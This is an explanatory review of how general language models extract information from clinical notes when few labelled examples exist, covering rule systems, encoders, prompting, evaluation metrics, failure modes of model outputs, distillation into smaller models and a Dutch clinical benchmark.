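# General language models on clinical text with few labelled examples: what they make possible and how their outputs fail

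## Clinical text, labelled data and what a general language model changes

Clinical text is the part of a medical record that staff write in ordinary language, including admission notes, discharge letters, radiology reports and nursing entries. The rest of the record is structured data, stored in fields with fixed codes or units, such as a diagnosis code or a potassium level. A computer can count these directly. Information extraction means filling such fields from the text, so that a researcher can find every patient with a certain disease without reading each note.

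For decades, each new question about clinical text needed its own extraction tool, and most of the better tools needed thousands of examples that experts had labelled by hand. A general language model, which is a large model trained on broad text that performs tasks from written instructions, can attempt the same work with a handful of examples or none. This is attractive to hospitals with few spare staff, but it doesn't show how often the model is right or whether anyone will notice its mistakes.

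### Why so much detail sits in free text

*Unlocking the Potential of Electronic Health Records for Health Research* points out that nobody can predict every field a patient's story will need, and that filling in dozens of them is too much to ask of busy staff. Codes also lose information, such as a doctor's uncertainty. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* compares a code for "referral to psychogeriatrician" with the kind of line a family doctor types, "Rev 4 w ?refer pyscho ger", whose question mark the code can't record.

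In *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at University College London Hospitals. Over 85% rated structured recording of problems, medications and allergies as important or very important, but only 18 of 39 always or usually used the coded problem list in outpatient clinics, and 10 of 40 did so on ward rounds. This was because they wanted to record nuance, they were short of time, and the coded screens were clumsy. They also thought the lists were too incomplete to trust, so they relied on the notes instead, which kept the lists incomplete.

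In *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) ran concept-finding software over the notes of 1.8 million Dutch general practice patients and looked for a similar coded entry in the same patient's record. Only 13% of the concepts from the notes had one. The share was 36% for diagnoses and other conditions, so part of the gap is detail that no doctor would bother to code, but the notes also contain a good deal of real disease that was not coded. These measurements are more useful than the popular claim that 80% of health record data is unstructured, which *The Revival of the Notes Field* calls "never proved" and Seinen, Kors and colleagues trace to business data.

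### Why labels are scarce

A label is the correct answer that a person attaches to a text, for example that a report mentions a fracture or rules one out. Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, reviewed 110 studies and found that most trained on hundreds or thousands of documents, even when far more were available. One study used 562 out of 2.5 million. They attribute the small training sets to labelling, which is slow and produces labels so specific to one question that the next project can rarely reuse them.

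Clinical notes have to be labelled by people who understand them, and those people are busy treating patients. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians judged whether the writer of each intensive care note thought the patient was getting better or worse. Labelling 300 notes took 15 months, and all five agreed on only 32, so the correct label was in dispute for most of the notes.

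Hospitals can't send labelling out to cheap online workers as other industries do, partly because notes identify patients (*Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers*). Rare conditions add to the difficulty because even a large set of reports may contain few examples. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. Their 4,200 training reports contained 8,017 mentions of the findings they studied, but only nine concerned pulmonary tuberculosis.

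Labels borrowed from another hospital are of limited help. Spasic and Nenadic cite several studies in which a model lost much of its accuracy when moved to a new institution. One reason is that abbreviations can be ambiguous. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives the example of "PCI", which can mean a procedure on the heart's arteries or preventive radiation to the brain. Language is another reason, since over 80% of the datasets were in English in the 65 studies that Sakai and Lam (2026) reviewed in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025) describe how German complicated labelling at a Stuttgart hospital. One annotator would mark "Rückenschmerzen" (back pain) as a single symptom, while another would split it into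 a body part and a pain. The team had to write new guidelines before labelling could continue.

### One sentence, three methods

An emergency department note might read, "consider pneumonia, no fever, father had diabetes". A keyword search would attribute all three conditions to the patient, who may have none of them. Ji (2024), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models*, names the properties a tool has to get right: certainty (whether the condition is present, negated, possible or hypothetical), temporality (whether it is current or past) and experiencer (whether it is the patient's or a relative's). In this note, pneumonia is possible, fever is absent, and the diabetes is the father's.

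**Hand-written rules** came first. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) tested NegEx, a method for spotting negated findings. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended it to temporality and experiencer. After another program finds the names of the conditions, ConText marks each one by default as affirmed, recent and the patient's own, then looks for trigger terms. A trigger such as "no" changes the relevant value for every condition after it, up to the end of the sentence or a termination term such as "but".

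Going by the published term lists, ConText would correctly mark fever as negated in the invented sentence, because of "no", and correctly assign the diabetes to someone other than the patient, because of "father". But "consider" is not on the list of triggers, so pneumonia would keep its default values and be recorded as a current illness of the patient. ConText would also mark the father's diabetes as negated, because no termination term stands between "no" and "diabetes" (a comma doesn't count).

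Someone has to spot both mistakes, write new rules and check that these don't cause errors in other sentences, as they often do. The rule system in *ClinicalBench* (2026) has 122 trigger patterns. In 11 of its 20 errors on a test sample, it treated a condition as merely possible because a word like "likely" was nearby, although physicians judged the condition present. But rules need no labelled examples, and anyone can look up why they produced a given answer.

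**Encoder models**, of which BERT (2018) is the best known, learn from labelled examples instead of relying on hand-written rules. Developers first train the model on a large amount of ordinary text by hiding words and having the model fill them in, which requires no labels. The model learns to represent each word using the words on both sides of it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of one task, until its last layer gives the right label.

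van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023), in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, did this with 12,419 labelled medical terms. A model with that training could well learn from examples that the "no" in the invented sentence stops at the comma, without anyone writing that down. But its only possible answers are "negated" and "not negated". It has nothing to offer on "consider" or on the father. For those the hospital needs more labels, and in the 90 reports on which Chapman, Chu and Dowling tested ConText, 8 of 1,620 conditions belonged to someone other than the patient. At that rate, collecting 100 examples of relatives' illnesses means labelling about 20,000 conditions.

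**Prompted general models** produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Their input, called a prompt, contains the note and an instruction in plain language. For the invented sentence, the instruction might ask for every condition mentioned, whether it is present, absent or possible, and whether it concerns the patient or a relative. Using an instruction alone is called zero-shot prompting, and adding a few worked examples makes it few-shot. In *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024) advise starting with no examples and adding some where edge cases go wrong. They also advise asking for the answer in a structured format such as JSON, which stores named fields and their values in a form other programs can read. The fixed list of fields and permitted values is called the schema.

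A correct reply to the invented sentence would have three entries, produced without anyone training the model specifically on negation or family history. People must still decide what they want, such as whether "consider pneumonia" counts as possible pneumonia or is only a reminder to order an X-ray. Rule writers and labellers make such decisions too, but when using a prompt, making them is nearly all of the work.

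### How researchers keep score

Scoring a model requires a reference standard, which is a set of human answers to compare with the model's. Suppose human labellers mark 20 of 100 notes as describing a patient with pneumonia. A tool flags 24 notes, including 18 of those 20, so it has raised 6 false alarms and missed 2 notes.

- Precision is the share of flagged notes that are right: 18/24 = 0.75.
- Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the tool found: 18/20 = 0.90.
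- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.

Accuracy would be 92%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 80%. F1 doesn't show whether a tool tends to miss cases or flag too many. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Calgary study, compared models with an existing chart review of 10,659 hospital patients. The smallest model had a mean recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.4. It might be adequate for initial screening if somebody reads what it flags, but it would be far too imprecise as a source of research data.

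Two other measures come up often. AUC applies to tools that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kappa measures inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people labelling the same text give the same answer, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The subtraction can make a large difference. In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, annotators agreed 72% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.4, which implies that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.957 for Weng and colleagues' two annotators, who labelled negation in radiology reports, and 0.19 for the five intensive care clinicians.

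On these measures, encoders usually beat rules when enough labels exist. In van Es and colleagues' Dutch comparison, the rules had an F1 of 0.857 and the best encoder had 0.944. The rules did worst on general practitioners' short notes, where about a third of the terms they marked as negated were not negated.

### The case for working without a training set

The first evidence that a general model might make labelling unnecessary came from work with GPT-3 on clinical notes in 2022. In *Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports*, Danhauser, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue, as others do, that older tools are inflexible because someone must write rules or label data for each task. One general model can handle many tasks, and a new question needs only a new instruction.

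Researchers tested nine models on 100 fictitious German paediatric letters, with four example letters in each prompt. The models had to identify body weight, age, symptoms, the specialties involved, genetic and infectious disease, and eligibility for an imaginary study. GPT-4o, the best of them, got every body weight and infectious disease right but reached an F1 of only 0.71 on symptoms. Real letters may be harder to process correctly.

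Weng and colleagues wanted to trigger alerts for worrying findings, so their labelling scheme put "R/O pneumonia" (rule out pneumonia) in the same category as a definite pneumonia. A researcher assembling a group of confirmed cases would want the two apart. Changing the question in this way means relabelling the reports and training again if the model is an encoder, but only editing the prompt if it is a general model.

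The team also estimated that labelling the 4,200 training reports would take an expert 63 to 126 hours, compared with 6 to 12 hours to write and refine a prompt. Encoders trained on those reports reached an F1 of 0.982 to 0.985, while GPT-5.3 Chat with ten examples reached 0.974. Labelling would therefore take about ten times as long for a gain of about one F1 point, though both time estimates are rough because the team reconstructed the prompt-writing time from logs and extrapolated the labelling time from a small sample. With 840 or fewer labelled training reports, which is the situation in most hospitals, the encoders had no significant advantage over any of the three general models tested.

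The saving can be larger for questions that clinicians now answer by reading charts. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* describes a search for patients with eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammatory disease of the gullet. A trained clinician needs 15 to 20 minutes per record. The prompted pipeline needs 10 to 12 seconds, but it took 60 to 80 hours to develop. At those rates, it makes up for its development time after roughly 200 to 300 patients.

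There are good reasons to keep using encoders. Jin and colleagues observed in 2024 that general models often fail to beat a fine-tuned BERT at simpler structuring tasks. Encoders are also much faster and cheaper to run. On Weng and colleagues' 1,200 test reports, an encoder took 57 seconds and cost about a cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80. Some hospitals are also not allowed to send their notes to the strongest model. Data protection rules limited Diaz Ochoa and colleagues to models on the hospital's own servers. Using a set of only 150 labelled notes, they fine-tuned an encoder that reached an F1 of 0.84 for symptoms and beat a prompted model of 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They held back only 15% of those notes for testing, about 22 texts, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

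"Without labels" is also a little misleading, because labels are needed to test a model as well as to train it. Weng and colleagues split their 6,000 reports into 4,200 for training, 600 for deciding when to stop training, and 1,200 for testing. Prompting a general model removes the need for the large training set, but the 1,200 test reports are still needed to establish that the F1 was 0.974. The team also used about 80 labelled reports to refine the prompt. They had to keep these out of the test set, because a prompt adjusted until it works on certain notes will look good on them.

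Testing can take much less work than training. Jin and colleagues recommend about 100 test cases, and at the pace of Weng and colleagues' annotator, labelling 100 radiology reports takes three hours. Most hospitals could manage this kind of local validation, which means testing the pipeline on the hospital's own labelled notes before anyone relies on it. But 100 cases are too few to measure performance well on anything rare. Weng and colleagues' 1,200 test reports contained only two mentions of pulmonary tuberculosis. ConText's test included eight conditions that belonged to patients' relatives. It found four of them, and the confidence interval for its recall ran from 22% to 78%.

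### How outputs fail

A rule system or a fine-tuned encoder can only return one of its built-in answers, but a general model can write any text, so it can fail in ways that the older tools could not. The table uses the invented sentence again, with a schema that permits the statuses "present", "absent" and "possible".

| Failure | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or refused | The reply is empty, or declines to discuss a patient | Unusable output |
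| Unreadable | The JSON stops before its closing bracket | Unusable output |
| Outside the schema | Pneumonia has the status "query" | Unusable output |
| Unsupported by the note | A fourth entry lists a cough | Silent error |
| Omitted | The father's diabetes does not appear | Silent error |
| Well formed and wrong | Diabetes is "present" and belongs to the patient | Silent error |

An unusable output is easy to notice because the receiving program can't store it, and someone can then run the note again or read it by hand. A silent error has the right form but the wrong content, so it enters the database looking like any other entry. An omission may or may not be silent. If the schema requires a value for diabetes, a simple check will catch a missing one, but if the instruction is to list whatever conditions the note mentions, no format check can detect that the list is one short. Silent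 errors also occurred before general language models, as in the ConText pneumonia example.

Danhauser and colleagues ran into both kinds. One of their models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with extra medical training, sometimes returned invalid JSON, even though the team had set all the models to follow a schema. They counted an empty or unreadable reply as wrong on every question, and the model's overall score was 74.5, against 82.8 for a general Llama of the same size. Its score would have been higher if they had counted only the readable replies, so a published accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers handled unreadable ones. Constrained decoding is meant to prevent invalid output by blocking every next token that would break the schema, but it doesn't check whether the values are correct.

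The silent errors were in the children's ages. GPT-4o always gave the age in completed years correctly, but it gave the age in completed months correctly only 72.5% of the time, and no other model did better than 53.2% on months. Unreadable replies are very unlikely to explain GPT-4o's errors, because it scored perfectly on years and body weight. The wrong answers were whole numbers in the right field, so they could be found only by comparing them with the correct ages.

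## GPT-3 on clinical notes in 2022: the first evidence for working without labels

Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, tested GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, on five extraction tasks. Earlier teams had got poor results with GPT-3 on biomedical text, but here it did better than most of the tools it was compared with, some of which had needed labelled training data. Gordon (2022), in *Large language models help decipher clinical notes*, quotes the study's senior author, David Sontag, as saying that people could now build an extractor for each new use "with a few minutes of work". That was optimistic, since Weng and colleagues' prompt took hours to write and the esophagitis pipeline took more than a week.

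### Five tasks on notes that could leave the hospital

GPT-3 ran only on OpenAI's servers, and the agreements covering most shared clinical datasets forbade sending notes there. The team therefore used the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), a public, de-identified collection of note snippets from four hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota. CASI had labels only for abbreviations, so two of the authors labelled snippets for three more tasks. For each task, they labelled the same 105 snippets separately and then resolved their disagreements together. The team used five of the snippets to design the prompt and the other 100 for testing. The remaining task used abstracts of clinical trials.

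The table gives the main results, with the medication status task split into two rows. "One example" means the prompt contained one worked example.

| Task | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expand an abbreviation | Accuracy 0.86, no examples | 0.71, a model pre-trained on millions of hospital notes |
| List the treatments a trial compared | 17 of 20 abstracts right, no examples | 7 of 20, an encoder trained on 4,800 labelled abstracts |
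| Find what a pronoun refers to | Recall 0.75, precision 0.77, one example | 0.73 and 0.60, a model trained on non-clinical text |
| List the medications | Recall 0.90, precision 0.92, one example | 0.73 and 0.67, software that looks terms up in a medical vocabulary |
| Say whether each is active, discontinued or neither | Accuracy 0.89, one example | 0.86, a language model fine-tuned on 20 snippets |
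| Match each dose to its medication | F1 0.80, one example | 0.67, encoders trained on ten labelled notes |

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Always choosing an abbreviation's most common meaning would score 0.79, so 0.86 is a modest gain, though GPT-3 did much better than that strategy on rare meanings. The accuracy for medication status covers only the 241 of 340 medications that every version of the GPT-3 prompt had found. The encoders that GPT-3 beat on doses were trained on only ten notes, so that result is little evidence that GPT-3 would do better at a hospital with thousands of labels.

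The trial abstracts are the best test of GPT-3 against a well-trained encoder, though there were only 20, and the result depends on the scoring. The encoder did better when the team scored the models word by word, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.61. GPT-3 did much better at identifying which treatments each trial had compared, which is what a reader wants to know, even though the team helped the encoder by assuming that someone would split and merge its answers correctly.

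CASI's labels were on the internet, so GPT-3's training data might have included them. To check, the team picked 50 previously unlabelled abbreviations from the same collection. GPT-3 expanded 47 correctly, although these were easier than the original set.

### The program that tidied the replies

GPT-3 returned ordinary text, but the team needed lists and labels. For each task, they wrote a short program, called a resolver, to convert the text into a list or label.

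One snippet mentions three drugs. The patient takes Kadian at home, and the doctor is stopping Dilaudid and wants to continue Levaquin. With no example in the prompt, GPT-3 replied with a list: Kadian (active), Dilaudid (discontinued), Levaquin (active). The resolver then processes this reply.

1. It replaces line breaks with commas, so that vertical and horizontal lists look the same.
2. Two search patterns separate each name from its status, which gives three pairs.
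3. It deletes doses and routes, such as "10 mg" or "patch". This reply has none.
4. It deletes any word in a drug name that does not occur in the note. All three names occur, so they stay.
5. It drops entries that now consist only of filler words or punctuation. Again there are none.

The result is three drug names, each with a status, which a database can store. The resolver needed 32 lines of code because some replies put the status after a colon and others grouped the drugs under headings. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the replies more uniform, which cut the resolver to 8 lines and raised precision on drug names from 0.83 to 0.92. On the pronoun task, the resolver shrank from 50 lines to one. The example helped mainly by showing the format, since examples with deliberately wrong answers worked as well as correct ones on the pronoun task.

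Even this first success depended on the resolver to repair GPT-3's output, so the published scores measure the two together. Step 4 also gives some protection against invented drugs, but it would have deleted "hydromorphone" if GPT-3 had used that generic name instead of "Dilaudid".

No step checks whether the status is right. The paper prints another reply to the same snippet, from a prompt with a correct worked example, that labels all three drugs "discontinued". Two of the three statuses are wrong, but the resolver would accept the reply because it is correctly formatted and every drug name appears in the note.

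Constrained decoding has since become available, but repair layers are still in use. In *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes*, O'Brien Del Campo, Lituiev and colleagues (2026) tried up to three times to repair malformed JSON. If that failed, their program entered "Unspecified" with a failure code. It also entered "Unspecified" when a note didn't mention the subject, so the two cases can't be told apart without the failure codes.

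### What went wrong with GPT-3's answers

The most worrying fault Agrawal and colleagues report is that GPT-3 tends to give an answer where none exists. They first used two prompts, one asking for active medications and one for discontinued medications, each with the words "if any". This worked when a note had one of each. When a note had two active medications and no discontinued ones, GPT-3 usually answered the second prompt by listing active medications. The team switched to a single prompt that asked for every medication with its status. Gordon describes a related risk that, if the note doesn't say why a patient takes a drug, the model may supply the most common reason. Such an answer is harder to catch because it will often be true.

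Other errors were small mismatches with the labelling rules. GPT-3 would give a duration as "X weeks" where the rules required "for X weeks". In one trial abstract it correctly named both treatments, inhaled fluticasone and placebo, but scored an F1 of only 0.70, partly because the labellers had left out the word "inhaled". Annotation guidelines often run to several pages and were hard to fit in full into a prompt. Wording did not explain every low score. GPT-3's F1 for matching durations to drugs was 0.16, below the encoders' 0.21.

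All the texts were in English, and the CASI notes were mostly dictated, but not every hospital dictates its notes. The same restrictions that would stop a hospital from sending its own notes to OpenAI kept the team from testing GPT-3 on the standard clinical datasets.

### Using the answers to train a smaller model

The team got around this by using GPT-3 as a labeller. Training on imperfect labels that are easy to produce is called weak supervision. It is also called distillation when a larger model, the teacher, produces the labels for a smaller one, the student. The student can run inside the hospital even if the teacher can't.

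Agrawal and colleagues took GPT-3's expansions of the CASI abbreviations, discarded those that did not closely match a permitted answer, and kept the 75% of the rest that looked most reliable. They fine-tuned PubMedBERT, an encoder pre-trained on medical papers, on these labels. Its accuracy was 0.90, compared with GPT-3's 0.86. On intensive care notes from a different hospital, which the team was not allowed to send to GPT-3, the fine-tuned PubMedBERT reached 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the earlier model, which was pre-trained on notes from that hospital.

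Later teams combined model-made labels with a few human ones. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, Hsu and Roberts (2024) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on as few as three labelled notes and used it to label the rest of the training notes. They then trained PubMedBERT on those labels first and on the human ones second. When PubMedBERT was trained on three human-labelled notes alone, its F1 was 0.66 for medication details and 0.28 for expressions of time. Training on Llama 2's labels first raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.75.

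With 50 human-labelled notes, the students came within about 2 to 6 points of encoders trained on the full human-labelled sets. But on time expressions, adding the model's labels now lowered F1 by 1.3 points. Hsu and Roberts think the human labels were enough by then and the model's labels mostly added noise. They argue for using a student largely because it saves computing time. They estimate that labelling 59,652 discharge summaries on one graphics processor would take 727 days with Llama 2 and about 18 hours with PubMedBERT.

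In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used stronger teacher models from OpenAI and Google to label 2,096 documents. They compared the teachers with student models trained on the teachers' labels and with encoders trained on human labels.

| F1 | Teacher | Student | Encoder with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
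| Medications | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Symptoms | 0.73 | 0.68 | Too few labels to train one |

Models trained on human labels scored higher in both comparisons, but their lead may be slightly exaggerated. Two medical students reviewed a sample of the best models' false positives and judged that in 63% to 82% of them the model was right and the reference standard was wrong. An encoder trained on labels from the same annotators who labelled the test set may learn their habits, including their mistakes.

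### Whether the teacher's errors carry over

A student model learns some of its teacher's errors, depending on the type of error. If the teacher labels "consider pneumonia" as a definite pneumonia one time in five, at random, four out of five examples are still right, and a student that sees enough of them will learn the correct rule. This is how a student can outperform its teacher. If the teacher makes the mistake every time, the student will learn it too. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a study of medical images, summarises the theory that errors that fall unevenly across cases leave a bias that more data doesn't remove, unless someone corrects for it.

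Weng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on clinical text. They prompted general models to find negations in radiology reports and also trained encoders on the models' labels. Encoders trained on human labels had an F1 0.042 higher with at most 840 training reports and 0.022 higher with 1,260 or more. Systematic errors in the models' labels would produce a gap like this, which narrows with more reports but doesn't close.

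They then compared two encoders that differed only in their training labels, which came from humans for one and from GPT-5.3 Chat for the other. They looked at 29 mentions that only the second encoder got wrong, and GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them. This doesn't prove that the encoder inherited those mistakes from GPT-5.3 Chat, but the encoder trained on human labels got all 29 right, so the mentions weren't simply too hard for an encoder.

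The student model introduced the other 16 errors. Some student models also did worse than the teacher on particular kinds of text. GPT-5.3 Chat and a BERT model trained on human labels each found 97% of terse negations such as "(–) Metastasis", but a BERT model trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels found only 66%. A hospital therefore has to test the student model directly rather than rely on the teacher's score. Still, the teacher's labels for all 4,200 training reports cost about $76, so many hospitals would accept a loss of two F1 points.

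A large "teacher" model can also write the questions used to train a smaller "student" model. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* (Woo, Burkhart and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write over 630,000 questions and answers about discharge summaries, including questions that the summaries couldn't answer. On 1,000 model-written questions that people had checked, a student with 8 billion parameters scored 89% and its teacher 76%. Much of the student's advantage came from recognising when the answer was missing. Another student, trained without unanswerable questions, got none of the 241 unanswerable yes-or-no questions right, a more extreme form of the fault seen earlier in GPT-3.

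However, the teacher did best on an established test of clinical trial eligibility that it had not written. The questions and answers it wrote also contained systematic mistakes, such as giving only one end of a 60–70% range, or judging a woman's haemoglobin by the normal range for men. With so many training pairs, some mistakes like these almost certainly reached the students.

OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, so *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* did not use GPT-4 as a teacher.

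Model-made labels are riskier for testing than for training. If 100 of 2,000 patients have a disease, a model that correctly labels 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy will label 95 sick patients and 95 healthy ones as having it. A perfect tool scored against those labels would find 95 of the 190 supposed cases, so its recall would appear to be 50%. Simulations in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) likewise showed a large bias that depended strongly on how common the condition was.

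### Two early models on veterans' cancer notes

A hospital that can't use an outside service might run a general model on its own machines instead of training a student model. In *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, He, Moldenhauer and colleagues (2025) tried this at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, on notes about cancers such as lymphoma and myeloma. They ruled out OpenAI's models because the notes were too sensitive, and gave zero-shot prompts to Google's FLAN-T5 and Meta's Llama 2.

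FLAN-T5 found 16 of 137 mentions of performance status (a standard score for how well a patient copes with daily activities) and 263 of 1,347 mentions of a diagnosis. Performance status should be one of the easier things to find, since doctors usually write it as a fixed abbreviation and a number, such as "ECOG 1". FLAN-T5 also made up passages that were not in the notes. Llama 2 had trouble even following the instructions.

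The team went back to hand-written rules. For performance status, the rules reached an F1 of 0.96 in notes about White veterans and 0.90 in notes about Black veterans. For the main diagnosis, the F1 scores were 0.80 and 0.70, and the error rates differed significantly between the two groups. The team plans to use the rules' output as weak labels for fine-tuning newer language models.

The study appeared in October 2025, but FLAN-T5 dates from 2022 and Llama 2 from 2023. Newer models that hospitals can run themselves do much better. In *Using Open-Source Large Language Models to Identify Access to Germline Genetic Testing*, Li, Stringer and colleagues (2025) used models in the same veterans' health system to identify whether patients with breast cancer had been offered a genetic test. On 60 test patients, Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.64 and missed half the patients who had been offered one. A Llama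 3 model of the same size had an F1 of 0.91 and missed about 8%.

Answering one yes-or-no question per patient is easier than finding every mention of a diagnosis. The myeloma study by O'Brien Del Campo and colleagues is closer to the veterans' task, because its twelve fields included performance status. Their best Llama 3 set-up averaged an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for a set of existing encoders not fine-tuned on myeloma notes.

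## Nine open-weight models on 28 Dutch extraction tasks

The studies of veterans' notes tested too few models and questions to show whether a model that does well on one task will also do well on others. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction in Resource-Constrained Settings* (Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 28 tasks, all with Dutch text. A hospital can download such models and run them on its own machines. The models received a written instruction for each task but no worked examples.

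Llama 3.3 70B did best of the nine models, averaging 0.760 out of 1. An encoder trained separately for each task averaged 0.819. These averages are a poor guide to the advantage of training, because the results vary so much between kinds of task. Llama copied numbers out of reports almost perfectly but was almost useless at marking names and medical terms in the text.

### The DRAGON benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers for comparing models. DRAGON, which Bosma, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) describe in *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*, contains 28,824 reports on 22,895 patients from five Dutch care centres. Most are radiology or pathology reports, and half of the tasks come from one academic hospital. Models must answer questions that researchers face when they assemble a dataset, such as whether a report mentions a lung nodule, how large a pancreatic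 tumour is, or which words identify the patient. Trained investigators supervised by clinicians labelled the reports by hand, except in a task on hip arthritis, where GPT-4 labelled the 4,803 training reports and people labelled only the 172 test reports.

Outsiders can't download the reports. They upload a model to the Grand Challenge website, which runs it on the hidden reports and returns a score. This protects patients' privacy and makes it very unlikely that the test answers were in a model's training data, which was a worry with GPT-3 and the public CASI notes. But people who submit a model can't read the reports it got wrong, so explanations of its errors are partly guesswork.

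The encoder in the comparison is a large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Bosma and colleagues pre-trained it on about four million reports from a sixth Dutch hospital, then fine-tuned it on each task in turn with 175 to 12,627 labelled examples per task. Few hospitals could do this much pre-training and labelling for a new question.

### How the extraction tool works

Builtjes and colleagues wrote a free program, llm_extractinator, that runs any of the models on any of the tasks. One task is to decide whether a report mentions a kidney abnormality, and the program handles it as follows.

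1. The user writes a task file with a description and a schema. For the kidney task, the description lists what counts as abnormal, including cysts, stones and a removed kidney, and the schema permits "True" or "False".
2. The program measures the reports and sets the context length, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. Too small a value would cut off long reports, and too large a value would waste memory.
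3. It combines the description and the report into a prompt, along with a standing instruction to think step by step and then answer.
4. The model runs on a local computer and writes its reply.
5. The program checks the reply, which should be JSON, against the schema. If the reply doesn't fit, the program sends it back to the model for reformatting, up to three times. After that, it stores a placeholder and flags the report for someone to check.

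The standing instruction in step 3 also includes "Avoid expressing uncertainty". This made sense for the experiment, because a benchmark needs an answer for every report. It would be a bad idea for many fields in a hospital database, because an ambiguous report would get the same "True" as a clear one.

Most hospitals don't have powerful graphics processors, so the team concentrated on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also compressed every model to about four bits per parameter, which can reduce accuracy but lets a 14-billion-parameter model run on a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

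### Why the average misleads

Three models with 14 billion parameters came close to Llama 3.3 70B, which is five times their size. Phi-4 scored 0.751, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.748 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.744. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-Nemo 12B both scored 0.688, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.588 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.271.

Llama 3.3 beat RoBERTa on 14 of the 28 tasks and lost on 11. On the other three, the difference was no larger than RoBERTa's variation between training runs. The table gives their average scores for each kind of task.

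| Kind of task | Tasks | Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 8 | AUC | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| One choice among several categories | 6 | Kappa | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Several classifications per report | 4 | AUC or kappa | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Extracting numbers | 6 | Closeness to the true number | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Marking words in the text | 4 | F1 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

RoBERTa has the higher overall average because it won five tasks by a very wide margin: the four that involve marking words and one about selecting skin reports. Builtjes and colleagues calculate that without those five, Llama averages 0.858 and RoBERTa 0.814. But they chose the five after seeing the results, and leaving out a model's worst tasks always raises its average. A hospital would learn more from the row for the kind of task it has in mind than from either average.

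The average also combines measures with different chance levels, since guessing scores about 0.5 on AUC but about 0 on kappa. Llama 3.2 3B scored exactly 0.500 on all eight yes-or-no tasks, as a model would if it gave every report the same answer. About two thirds of its total came from AUC-scored tasks on which it did no better than chance, so even its average of 0.271 overstates its performance.

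### Numbers and categories

The general models did best at extracting numbers. The four strongest scored at least 0.87 on all six number tasks and averaged 0.971. Most of these tasks involved copying numbers from the report, though some reports required simple arithmetic, such as recording a 10 by 8 mm nodule as 9 mm or dividing one prostate measurement by another.

RoBERTa did worse, probably because it turns the report into a set of internal values and calculates its answer from those, which can lose the exact digits. A general model can copy the digits "23" from its prompt. Bosma and colleagues also cite the amount of training data. RoBERTa scored 0.955 or more on the three prostate measurements, for which it had about 18 times as many labelled reports as for tumour and nodule sizes.

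High scores on these tasks need careful reading. For each report, the benchmark calculates an error of

|true − given| / (true + given + tolerance)

and the final score is 1 minus the average error. The tolerance for tumour sizes is 4 mm. If the report gives 20 mm and the model returns 22 mm, the error is 2/46, or 0.04. If the model returns 10 mm, the error is 10/34, or 0.29, so even a tumour recorded at half its size earns a score of 0.71. RoBERTa scored between 0.78 and 0.85 on the three size tasks, yet Bosma and colleagues found that it came within 1 mm of the reported size for only 7% to 18% of lesions.

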